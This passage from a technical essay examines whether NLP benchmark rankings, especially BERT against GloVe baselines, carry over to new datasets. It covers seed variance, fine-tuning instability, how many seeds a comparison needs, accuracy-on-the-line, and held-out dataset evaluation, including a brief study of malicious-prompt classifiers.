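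On MNLI, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two models gave the same label to 93% of the examples on average. Accuracy varied much more on HANS pairs whose hypothesis rearranges words from the premise and does not follow from it. It ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. When the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. No model scored above 4% on passive sentences.

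The size of the test set cannot explain this spread, because with about 5,000 pairs the sampling error of a 28% accuracy is only 0.6 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two runs of the same model would differ by about 14 points on average. A researcher who trained one BERT model and one GloVe model could easily mistake such a gap for an effect of the embedding.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this kind of problem "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce models that do equally well on data from the same source as the training data but behave differently on other data. MNLI is an example. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, who introduced HANS, found that less than 0.1% of MNLI's training pairs contradict the word-overlap shortcut. If the test pairs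 are similar, a model that avoids the shortcut gains less than 0.1 points of accuracy, far less than the 1.2-point range of the 100 runs. Choosing the run with the best MNLI score is therefore a poor way to find one that avoids the shortcut.

The runs also seem to have reached different kinds of solution. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that, among the same 100 models, those that did well on the word-overlap pairs lie in a different region of low training loss from those that did badly, with higher loss in between. More training from the same point would probably not move a model from one region to the other. McCoy and colleagues suggest using models with stronger built-in preferences, or training data that cover more kinds of sentence.

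None of the 100 runs used a GloVe model, so they do not show that GloVe gives more consistent results. A small network on frozen GloVe vectors could be just as underspecified, because many settings of its weights may fit the source data equally well.

### Failed fine-tuning runs and their cures

Standard BERT's zeros on the hotel reviews look like a different problem, a failure to learn the task at all. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) count a run as failed if its final accuracy is no higher than it would be if the model always predicted the most common label. They fine-tuned BERT-large on small datasets and found that in failed runs the gradients almost vanished in the lower layers. Only the top layers changed much, and the training loss stayed at the level of guessing.

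A missing step in the optimiser was an important cause. BERT's developers used a version of Adam, which keeps a running average $m_t$ of the gradient and another, $v_t$, of its square. At step $t$, it changes each weight in proportion to $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Adam normally corrects for this, but BERT's original code left the correction out, which makes the early steps too large by a factor of

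$$\frac{1-\beta_1^t}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

With the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the steps are 3.2 times too large at the start, 6.5 times at step 10, 3.2 times at step 100 and 1.3 times at step 1,000. Three passes over a dataset of 2,500 examples, with 16 examples per step, take only about 470 steps, so the steps are too large throughout. On a dataset as large as MNLI, most of the training happens after the error has become negligible.

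In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) independently found the same cause. Without the correction, 48% of their 50 runs on RTE, a small inference dataset, scored below 55%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Restoring the correction greatly reduced the variation. They also got better and mostly steadier results by resetting BERT's top layers to random weights before fine-tuning, or by training for longer. On SST-2 cut down to 1,000 training examples, longer training raised mean accuracy from 89.7% to 90.9% and reduced the standard deviation from 1.5 to 0.5 points.

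Mosbach and colleagues recommend restoring the correction, keeping the learning rate small and training for 20 passes instead of three. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, this raised the mean score from 45.6 to 62.1 and cut the standard deviation from 25.6 to 1.8. They found that small datasets cause failures mainly because training on them involves too few steps. When they trained on only 1,000 examples but for as many steps as on the full dataset, almost all failures disappeared.

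I doubt that the same remedies would have fixed Park and colleagues' runs. Those runs used the Adadelta optimiser, so the step missing from BERT's version of Adam cannot be the cause. They also used BERT-base, in which Mosbach and colleagues saw no instability. Adadelta or the domain-adversarial training may have been responsible, but no published run isolates the effect of either. Longer training could even do harm, since Liu and colleagues' F1 on hotel reviews peaked early. Still, a different training procedure would probably have avoided most of the zeros, given Liu and colleagues' score of 83.0 and the stable results with frozen BERT. I would therefore not count the 2019 result as evidence that contextual embeddings generalise badly.

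None of these fixes addresses the variation on HANS, because all 100 models had learned MNLI well. A practitioner can catch a failed run by testing it on held-out source data, but that test would hardly distinguish between the 100 models. Mosbach and colleagues found that even successful runs with nearly the same training loss differed noticeably in accuracy on held-out source data.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

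Suppose a researcher trains models A and B with $n$ seeds each, and their scores have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ across seeds. The difference between the two mean scores then has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{n}}$$

A common standard is a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the models are equally good and detects a true difference $\delta$ 80% of the time. This requires $\delta$ to be at least $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

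$$n = \frac{7.85\,(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)}{\delta^2}$$

For a difference of two points between models with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of seeds needed is about $3.9\sigma^2$, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the number of seeds.

Published standard deviations differ widely. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-base and BERT-large on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. The next table combines its figures with those above, on the assumption that both models in a comparison have the same standard deviation.

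| Standard deviation | Where it occurred | Seeds per model to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | BERT-base on MRPC | 3 |
| 1.5 | BERT-large on SST-2, 1,000 training examples | 9 |
| 2.24 | BERT-large on MRPC | 20 |
| 2.5 | GloVe-based network on hotel reviews | 25 |
| 8.8 | Recurrent BERT on hotel reviews | 304 |
| 12 | BERT-base on the word-overlap pairs in HANS | 566 |

With few seeds, the researcher also has to estimate the standard deviation from them, which adds about one seed per model. For the GloVe-based network and recurrent BERT on hotel reviews, the formula gives 165 seeds each, so ten were far too few to tell which has the higher mean.

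Most researchers can run only five or ten seeds. With five, the test reliably detects a true difference only if it is at least about two standard deviations. That is 1.6 points for BERT-base on MRPC but 24 points on the word-overlap pairs in HANS. A few seeds are therefore often enough in-distribution but may be far too few on a new dataset, and the in-distribution variation does not show how many are needed there.

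Extra seeds do not reduce the sampling error from a small test set, because every run uses the same test examples. Those particular examples also cause part of the variation between seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* estimates that with unlimited test data, the standard deviation between seeds on MRPC would fall from 0.80 to 0.21 points for BERT-base, but only from 2.24 to 2.08 for BERT-large. BERT-base's seeds were thus nearly equally good, and the 15% that did best on validation data scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set.

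The calculation also assumes that the mean describes the runs reasonably well. It does not for standard BERT on the hotel reviews, where most runs scored either near zero or above 60 and hardly any scored near the mean of 22.5. Reports of such results are more informative if they include every score, the number of failed runs, and whether those runs had also failed on the source data.

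## Whether model rankings carry over to new datasets

One GloVe model and one BERT model can swap ranks on a new dataset by chance. Studies of dozens or hundreds of models give a better idea of how often the model that scores higher in-distribution also scores higher out-of-distribution. If it usually does, a benchmark's ranking is still useful even if every score falls on new data.

### Accuracy on the line

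Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on the source dataset against its accuracy on a target, and for many pairs of datasets the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested on a newer collection built the same way. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it only along the line.

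The points fit a line best after a probit transformation. This turns an accuracy into the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Miller and colleagues describe a simple case in which such a line arises. Two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, have inputs scattered around $\mu y$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $\theta^{\top}x$, and its in-distribution accuracy is

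$$I = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^{\top}\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the target dataset, $\mu$ is multiplied by $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ by $\gamma$, and the class centres also move in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to $\theta$, so this movement hardly affects the classifier. The OOD accuracy $O$ then satisfies

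$$\Phi^{-1}(O) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(I)$$

If $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, for example, models with in-distribution accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% score 81.5%, 87.5% and 94.8% on the target, which are drops of 8.5, 7.5 and 4.2 points. The best model has the smallest drop only because it is further along the same line. A smaller drop for BERT than for GloVe therefore does not prove that BERT is more robust to domain shift.

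Effective robustness corrects for this by measuring how far a model lies above the line:

$$\text{effective robustness} = O - \Phi\bigl(a\,\Phi^{-1}(I) + b\bigr)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of a line fitted to baseline models. For example, the line can be fitted to the film-review scores that Hendrycks and colleagues report for a bag-of-words model and six static-embedding models. From SST-2 to IMDb, this line predicts 85.7% for BERT-base, which scored 87.5%. Its effective robustness is therefore about 2 points, the same as that of the GloVe convolutional network. From IMDb to SST-2, BERT-base is 9 points above the line and the GloVe network is 2 points above it, but these differences mean little because the line explains only 9% of the variation among the baseline models.

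Pretraining does not always raise a model's accuracy on new data above what the linear trend predicts from its in-distribution accuracy. Pretrained image models followed the same trend as other models on CIFAR-10 and satellite images, but a different one on wildlife photographs. Miller and colleagues also found shifts with no clear linear trend. On tissue images from a new hospital, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95%.

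### The same pattern in question answering

The best early evidence for such a line in text comes from question answering. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tested more than 100 models trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions to be answered from Wikipedia passages. They followed the original procedure to write new questions about Wikipedia passages, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. Average F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell by 3.8 points on the *Times*, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. A straight line explained 97%, 90% and 89% of the variation in F1 on these three datasets, respectively.

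The table shows some of the models, including BiDAF, an older model that uses GloVe vectors.

| Model | F1 on SQuAD | F1 on Amazon | Drop | Rank on SQuAD | Rank on Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 | – | – |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 | 1 | 5 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 2 | 2 |
| BERT-large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 | 8 | 8 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 | 45 | 43 |
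| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 | 93 | 95 |

BERT's lead over BiDAF grew from 15.5 points on SQuAD to 24.6 on Amazon. After a probit transformation of the scores, a straight line through those two models predicts an Amazon score of 68.8 for the ELMo model, close to its actual 69.2. BERT's higher SQuAD score is therefore enough to explain its smaller drop. On the film reviews, by contrast, BERT and the GloVe network were nearly tied on IMDb, but BERT was far ahead on SST-2.

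The ranking was less reliable among the best models. XLNet beat its variant XLNet-123 by 0.2 points on SQuAD but lost to it by 4.0 on Amazon. The line may also fit better here than in most cross-dataset tests, because the questions for all the new test sets came from the same procedure, whereas hate speech datasets, for example, often differ in labelling rules.

### When higher benchmark scores go with worse transfer

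Higher accuracy on familiar data can also go with lower accuracy on new data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, retrained the last layer of image classifiers with different seeds and for one to ten passes over the data. On the tissue images, accuracy for familiar hospitals and accuracy for a new hospital often moved in opposite directions as training continued. They found inverse relations of varying strength on four of five further datasets. One was WildTime-arXiv, a text dataset of research papers in which the test papers are newer than the training papers. The training pass that scored best on papers from the training period was usually not the best on the newer papers.

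Shortcuts can raise a classifier's in-distribution accuracy while lowering its OOD accuracy. Suppose half the reviews in each dataset are so clear that every classifier labels them correctly. On the other half, opinion words predict the right label 70% of the time in both datasets, while genre predicts it 80% of the time in the source but only 40% in the target. A classifier that uses opinion words on this harder half is 85% accurate overall on both datasets. One that uses genre instead is 90% accurate in-distribution but 70% accurate OOD.

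Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) add in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong training labels, together with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make models' accuracy on the original dataset correlate negatively with their accuracy on new ones. This is a concern for hate speech data, where annotators have mislabelled whole groups of posts.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed inverse relations between in-distribution and OOD accuracy because of the models they selected. When they kept only classifiers trained for ten passes and combined all the seeds in one plot, the inverse pattern disappeared, leaving a group of models with similar in-distribution accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. Choosing the training pass by its in-distribution score can also hide the pattern, because it discards models that are slightly worse in-distribution but better OOD.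 Liu and colleagues saw this on text, where F1 on hotel reviews peaked early while F1 on software forums was still rising. It is unclear how common inverse relations are, and most of the detailed evidence comes from images.

### GLUE-X and BOSS

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLUE-X*, tested whether the ranking on GLUE, a popular collection of language tasks, holds on other data. They fine-tuned models on eight GLUE tasks and tested them on 13 OOD datasets. Models trained on SST-2, for example, had to classify reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian retailer Flipkart. The main results cover 19 pretrained transformers, of which these are six:

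| Model | GLUE average | GLUE-X average | Relative drop | OOD sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 87.1 | 81.3 | 6.7% | 92.4 |
| ELECTRA-large | 89.2 | 74.6 | 16.3% | 94.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.8 | 71.6 | 18.5% | 93.1 |
| BERT-large | 83.3 | 65.8 | 21.0% | 91.5 |
| BERT-base | 82.1 | 64.1 | 21.9% | 89.4 |
| T5-small | 80.4 | 65.4 | 18.6% | 89.4 |
| DistilBERT | 80.2 | 61.9 | 22.8% | 87.1 |

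The average relative drop in performance was about 20%, but this figure doesn't represent sentiment analysis well, since even DistilBERT scored 87% on the new sentiment datasets. Judging whether sentences are grammatical contributed much more to the drop, as the best model scored only 38 out of 100 on that task's out-of-distribution test.

The overall ranking was fairly stable. Of the 171 pairs of models, only 14 changed order between the two averages, which gives a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.83. None of those 14 pairs differed by more than 2.3 points on GLUE. Five of the changes came from T5-small overtaking models that had beaten it on GLUE, including BERT-base. A model's lead across many tasks was therefore a good sign that it would stay ahead on the new datasets if the lead was several points, but not if it was only one or two.

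Averages over eight tasks hide larger changes on single tasks. On MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, Yang and colleagues found that models with higher in-distribution scores tended to have lower OOD scores. T5-small had the second-highest OOD score, 71.6, while the much larger RoBERTa-large scored 65.2. Yang and colleagues suspect that the small number of test examples contributed to this pattern.

They also tried Kumar and colleagues' remedy on text, using RoBERTa-base for natural language inference. Training the head first and then fine-tuning did slightly better OOD than ordinary fine-tuning. Unlike in the image experiments, training only the head did badly both in-distribution and OOD, apparently because the frozen features were not good enough for this task.

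Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, introduced BOSS, a benchmark with more demanding shifts. It has five tasks, each with one source dataset and three OOD datasets (*Robustness in Large Language Models*, 2025). For sentiment, the source is Amazon reviews, and one OOD dataset is DynaSent, whose creators collected sentences that existing models tended to misclassify. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) summarises the results as a positive correlation between in-distribution and OOD performance.

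BOSS also compared fine-tuned models with large language models that received a few labelled examples in their prompts. Given enough source data, the fine-tuned models did better in-distribution, but the prompted models did better OOD. The prompted models' OOD advantage depends on the models and tasks. In Calderon and colleagues' sentiment tests, the best fine-tuned model beat the prompted Orca-7b by 12 points OOD.

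### What newer models have changed

Some older tests have become too easy to show much difference between good models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models and found several pairs of classification datasets on which the best model scored above 90% in-distribution and about the same out-of-distribution. Other shifts were still hard. On one pair of inference datasets, even the model that transferred best fell from 91% to 60%.

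Prompting can make the choice of source dataset matter less. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), four models of increasing size classified SST-2 reviews after seeing 16 examples per class from Rotten Tomatoes, another set of film reviews. The labels in the prompt were arbitrary words whose meaning the models had to infer from the examples. Accuracy ranged from 44% for the weakest model to 92% for the strongest. But the test used only 100 reviews, and the two datasets differ little because SST-2's sentences come from the Rotten Tomatoes collection.

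It is also hard to tell whether a target dataset is new to a large language model, because the model's pretraining text may include it, possibly with its labels. A fine-tuned BERT at least has a clearly defined source dataset.

### Whether one OOD result predicts another

Researchers often use a single OOD dataset to decide whether a model generalises. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one is enough. They fine-tuned seven OPT and OLMo2 models on 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, two natural language inference datasets, then tested each model on seven other datasets. The next table gives the accuracy on some of these tests after training on SNLI, averaged over three runs. Guessing gives 50%.

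| Model | SNLI | MNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 2.7 billion parameters | 94.2 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 50.6 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 94.3 | 78.2 | 68.8 | 49.5 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 95.3 | 82.0 | 70.2 | 48.6 |
| OPT, 30 billion | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 90.6 | 70.7 | 56.9 | 64.6 |
| OLMo2, 13 billion | 80.4 | 61.4 | 54.7 | 54.8 |
| OLMo2, 32 billion | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 69.6 |

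Every OPT model beat every OLMo2 model on SciTail, which consists of science questions. On PAWS, whose sentence pairs share nearly all their words, every OLMo2 model beat every OPT model. The same was true after training on MNLI. Which family appeared to generalise better therefore depended on the test dataset. The two largest models were only 2 points apart on SNLI, but the OPT model led by 16 points on SciTail and trailed by 20 on PAWS.

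Boglioni and colleagues also compared OOD scores within each fine-tuning run. As a model improves in-distribution, its scores on all the new datasets may rise together, which would make the datasets appear to agree. To remove this effect, they measured the model at many points $t$ during training. For each OOD dataset $d$, they fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts the OOD score $O_t^d$ from the in-distribution score $I_t$, and then correlated what was left over:

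$$e_t^d = O_t^d - f^d(I_t), \qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2} = \mathrm{corr}\bigl(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2}\bigr)$$

The leftover $e_t^d$ is similar to effective robustness, except that the baseline comes from other points in training instead of other models. If $\rho$ is positive, the model tends to do unexpectedly well on both datasets at the same time. Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern. The same two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and the correlations did not get stronger with model size.

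These correlations are less direct evidence for choosing between BERT and GloVe than the accuracies are, because they describe changes as a single model trains. Some of those changes may be noise. The experiments use only inference datasets, with small training sets. Boglioni and colleagues also could not rule out that the models had seen some test data in pretraining. Results on sentiment datasets may agree more often, since those datasets usually differ less in what they require of a model.

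### Holding out whole datasets

Combining several datasets does not by itself make a test out-of-distribution. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gives the clearest recent example.

Fomin trained classifiers to separate malicious prompts to language models from harmless ones, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The classifiers were logistic regressions on frozen vectors from a language model, so the design resembles a simple classifier on frozen BERT.

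Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, training repeatedly on four fifths of the combined data and testing on the rest, so each test set contained prompts from the same datasets as the training set. He then left out one whole dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one. With vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, the ROC-AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. Across four language models, the difference was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

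The ordinary test was too easy partly because a prompt's label could often be predicted from its dataset. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 17 remained, of which six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. The fake news corpus that Verma audited has the same weakness, since its labels depend on the publisher. On five of Fomin's datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, the weighted difference between the two tests was still 12.5 points, so the problem was not limited to datasets with a single label.

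The overall ROC-AUC with whole datasets held out combines scores from separately trained classifiers into one ranking. Some classifiers may give higher scores than others in general, which could account for part of the gap. Comparisons within single datasets avoid this problem. On six datasets with official test sets, accuracy was still 1.2 to 25.4 points lower when the classifier had not trained on that dataset. Freezing a contextual model is therefore not enough to prevent a large drop, but Fomin tested no static embedding, so the results do not show whether GloVe would have lost less.

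### Ranking domains without labels

Testing on many datasets requires labels for all of them. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) tried to predict without labels where a classifier would do well or badly. They used tweets from 15 US cities, labelled for offensive language, and Amazon reviews from 15 product categories. The classifiers included a linear model, RoBERTa-base and a prompted Llama-3.1-8B.

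Rammouz and colleagues used a second model to predict which texts each classifier would get wrong. They estimated the classifier's accuracy in a new domain as the share of texts with no predicted error, then compared the estimated ranking of the domains with the true one. Large language models predicted errors better and more consistently than the alternatives, which included a measure of semantic drift. The ranking was more reliable when the domains differed more in true accuracy and when the predicted errors matched the classifier's real ones.

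A short calculation shows why. Suppose the second model catches a share $r$ of the real errors and wrongly predicts an error for a share $f$ of the correctly classified texts. If the true error rate is $e$, the estimated one is

$$\hat{e} = re + f(1-e) = f + (r-f)e$$

With $r = 0.6$ and $f = 0.1$, true error rates of 10% and 20% become estimates of 15% and 20%, which keeps the order but halves the gap. If $f$ rises to 0.17 in the easier domain, its estimate becomes 21% and the order reverses. The order can stay the same despite such differences in $f$ only if the true gap is large.

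The method ranks domains for a single classifier. It could help someone decide where to collect labels first, but it was not designed to choose between BERT and GloVe. Comparing them with this method would require equally good error predictions for both, and the second model might predict one classifier's mistakes better than the other's.

### Rankings of text embeddings in 2026

Many people now choose an embedding from the MTEB leaderboard. Two studies from May 2026 examined how much its rankings depend on which datasets are used, how scores are combined and how the texts are worded.

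Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks*, ranked the models again using 15 ways of combining their scores. They also varied the datasets by grouping those whose model scores had a correlation above 0.9, then picking one dataset at random from each group. They considered a model's ranking robust if it varied little across these choices.

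For classification, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model built from a large language model, stayed at the top in all five languages examined in detail. This result concerns how scores are combined, not the choice of datasets. Across all nine types of task, only a few models were consistently strong. Grouping similar datasets also shows that a long list of them can contain less evidence than it seems to. In English clustering, where a model must sort texts into clusters without labels, five of the nine datasets were so similar that they formed a single group, leaving only five groups in total.

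MTEB's classification tests train and test a simple classifier on the same dataset. A stable ranking there means that a model does well on many datasets when a new classifier is trained for each, not that a classifier trained on one will work on another. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues also drew only three random selections of datasets for each task and language, a small sample for measuring how much ranks vary.

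*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026) changed the texts instead, using a language model to paraphrase, shorten, lengthen or translate them, or change their style. This was repeated three times with different seeds. On 19 English datasets, the scores of all 11 models fell, by 8.4 points on average. NV-Embed-v2 fell from first place to fourth, and F2LLM-v2-4B rose from second to first. Larger models scored higher, but in most cases the gap between scores on the original and rewritten texts stayed at around 5 points.

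Nearly half of the average drop came from translation, which does not matter to someone who will only classify English texts. Without translation, the drop was 4.6 points. The new ranking of the models uses the full score, so translation may have affected it too. Human raters gave the rewritten texts an average of 4.1 out of 5 for quality. But Frank and Afli used only a sentence similarity dataset to check whether the labels still applied. On that dataset, 88 to 96% of ratings changed by no more than one point on a six-point scale. A rewritten review could lose some of its sentiment, and a lower score would then not be due to the embedding. Texts rewritten by one language model may also differ from the originals in more uniform ways than texts from a new source.

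### Reading a benchmark gain

A benchmark gain is more convincing if it also appears on several target datasets collected by different people. A single target can be very misleading, as OPT and OLMo2 show. If two models were equally good, a given model would lead on two out of two independent datasets 25% of the time, but on five out of five only 3% of the time. Similar datasets add less evidence, so a lead on nine datasets that form five groups is closer to five pieces of evidence than to nine.

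No part of a target dataset should be in the training data. In Fomin's experiments, an official test set gave almost the same ROC-AUC as cross-validation, 0.997, because its prompts came from datasets that the classifier had trained on. Someone with five labelled datasets can train both BERT and GloVe classifiers on four, test them on the fifth, and repeat this until each dataset has been held out once. The settings and the length of training should not depend on the held-out dataset, or the test is no longer fair.

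A second metric can reveal a different kind of failure. On *New York Times* articles, XLNet lost nearly 10 points of F1 but about 40 points of exact match, the share of answers identical to a correct one, because it often found roughly the right words but not the exact answer. Similarly, in classification with rare labels, reporting ROC-AUC alongside macro-F1 can help to show whether a model ranks the texts poorly or its threshold is badly placed.

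Models need to be tested over several seeds on the target dataset as well as the source. When Boglioni and colleagues trained the largest OLMo2 model on MNLI, its accuracy on SNLI averaged 81.8% over three runs, with a spread of 24.8 points. That would fit two runs near 96% and one near guessing, in which case a single run could have shown either result.

Finally, the comparison should include a static baseline, ideally GloVe or fastText with both a simple classifier and a convolutional network. GLUE-X and the tests of OPT and OLMo2 compare only pretrained transformers, so they don't measure how much a contextual model gains over static embeddings on new data. Because the SQuAD tests included the GloVe-based BiDAF, they could show that BERT's lead over it grew on Amazon reviews, and that BERT's higher SQuAD score was enough to explain the growth. A static baseline takes little compute to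 train, and if it comes within a point or two of BERT on several held-out datasets, BERT's larger lead on the benchmark is a weak reason to use the bigger model.
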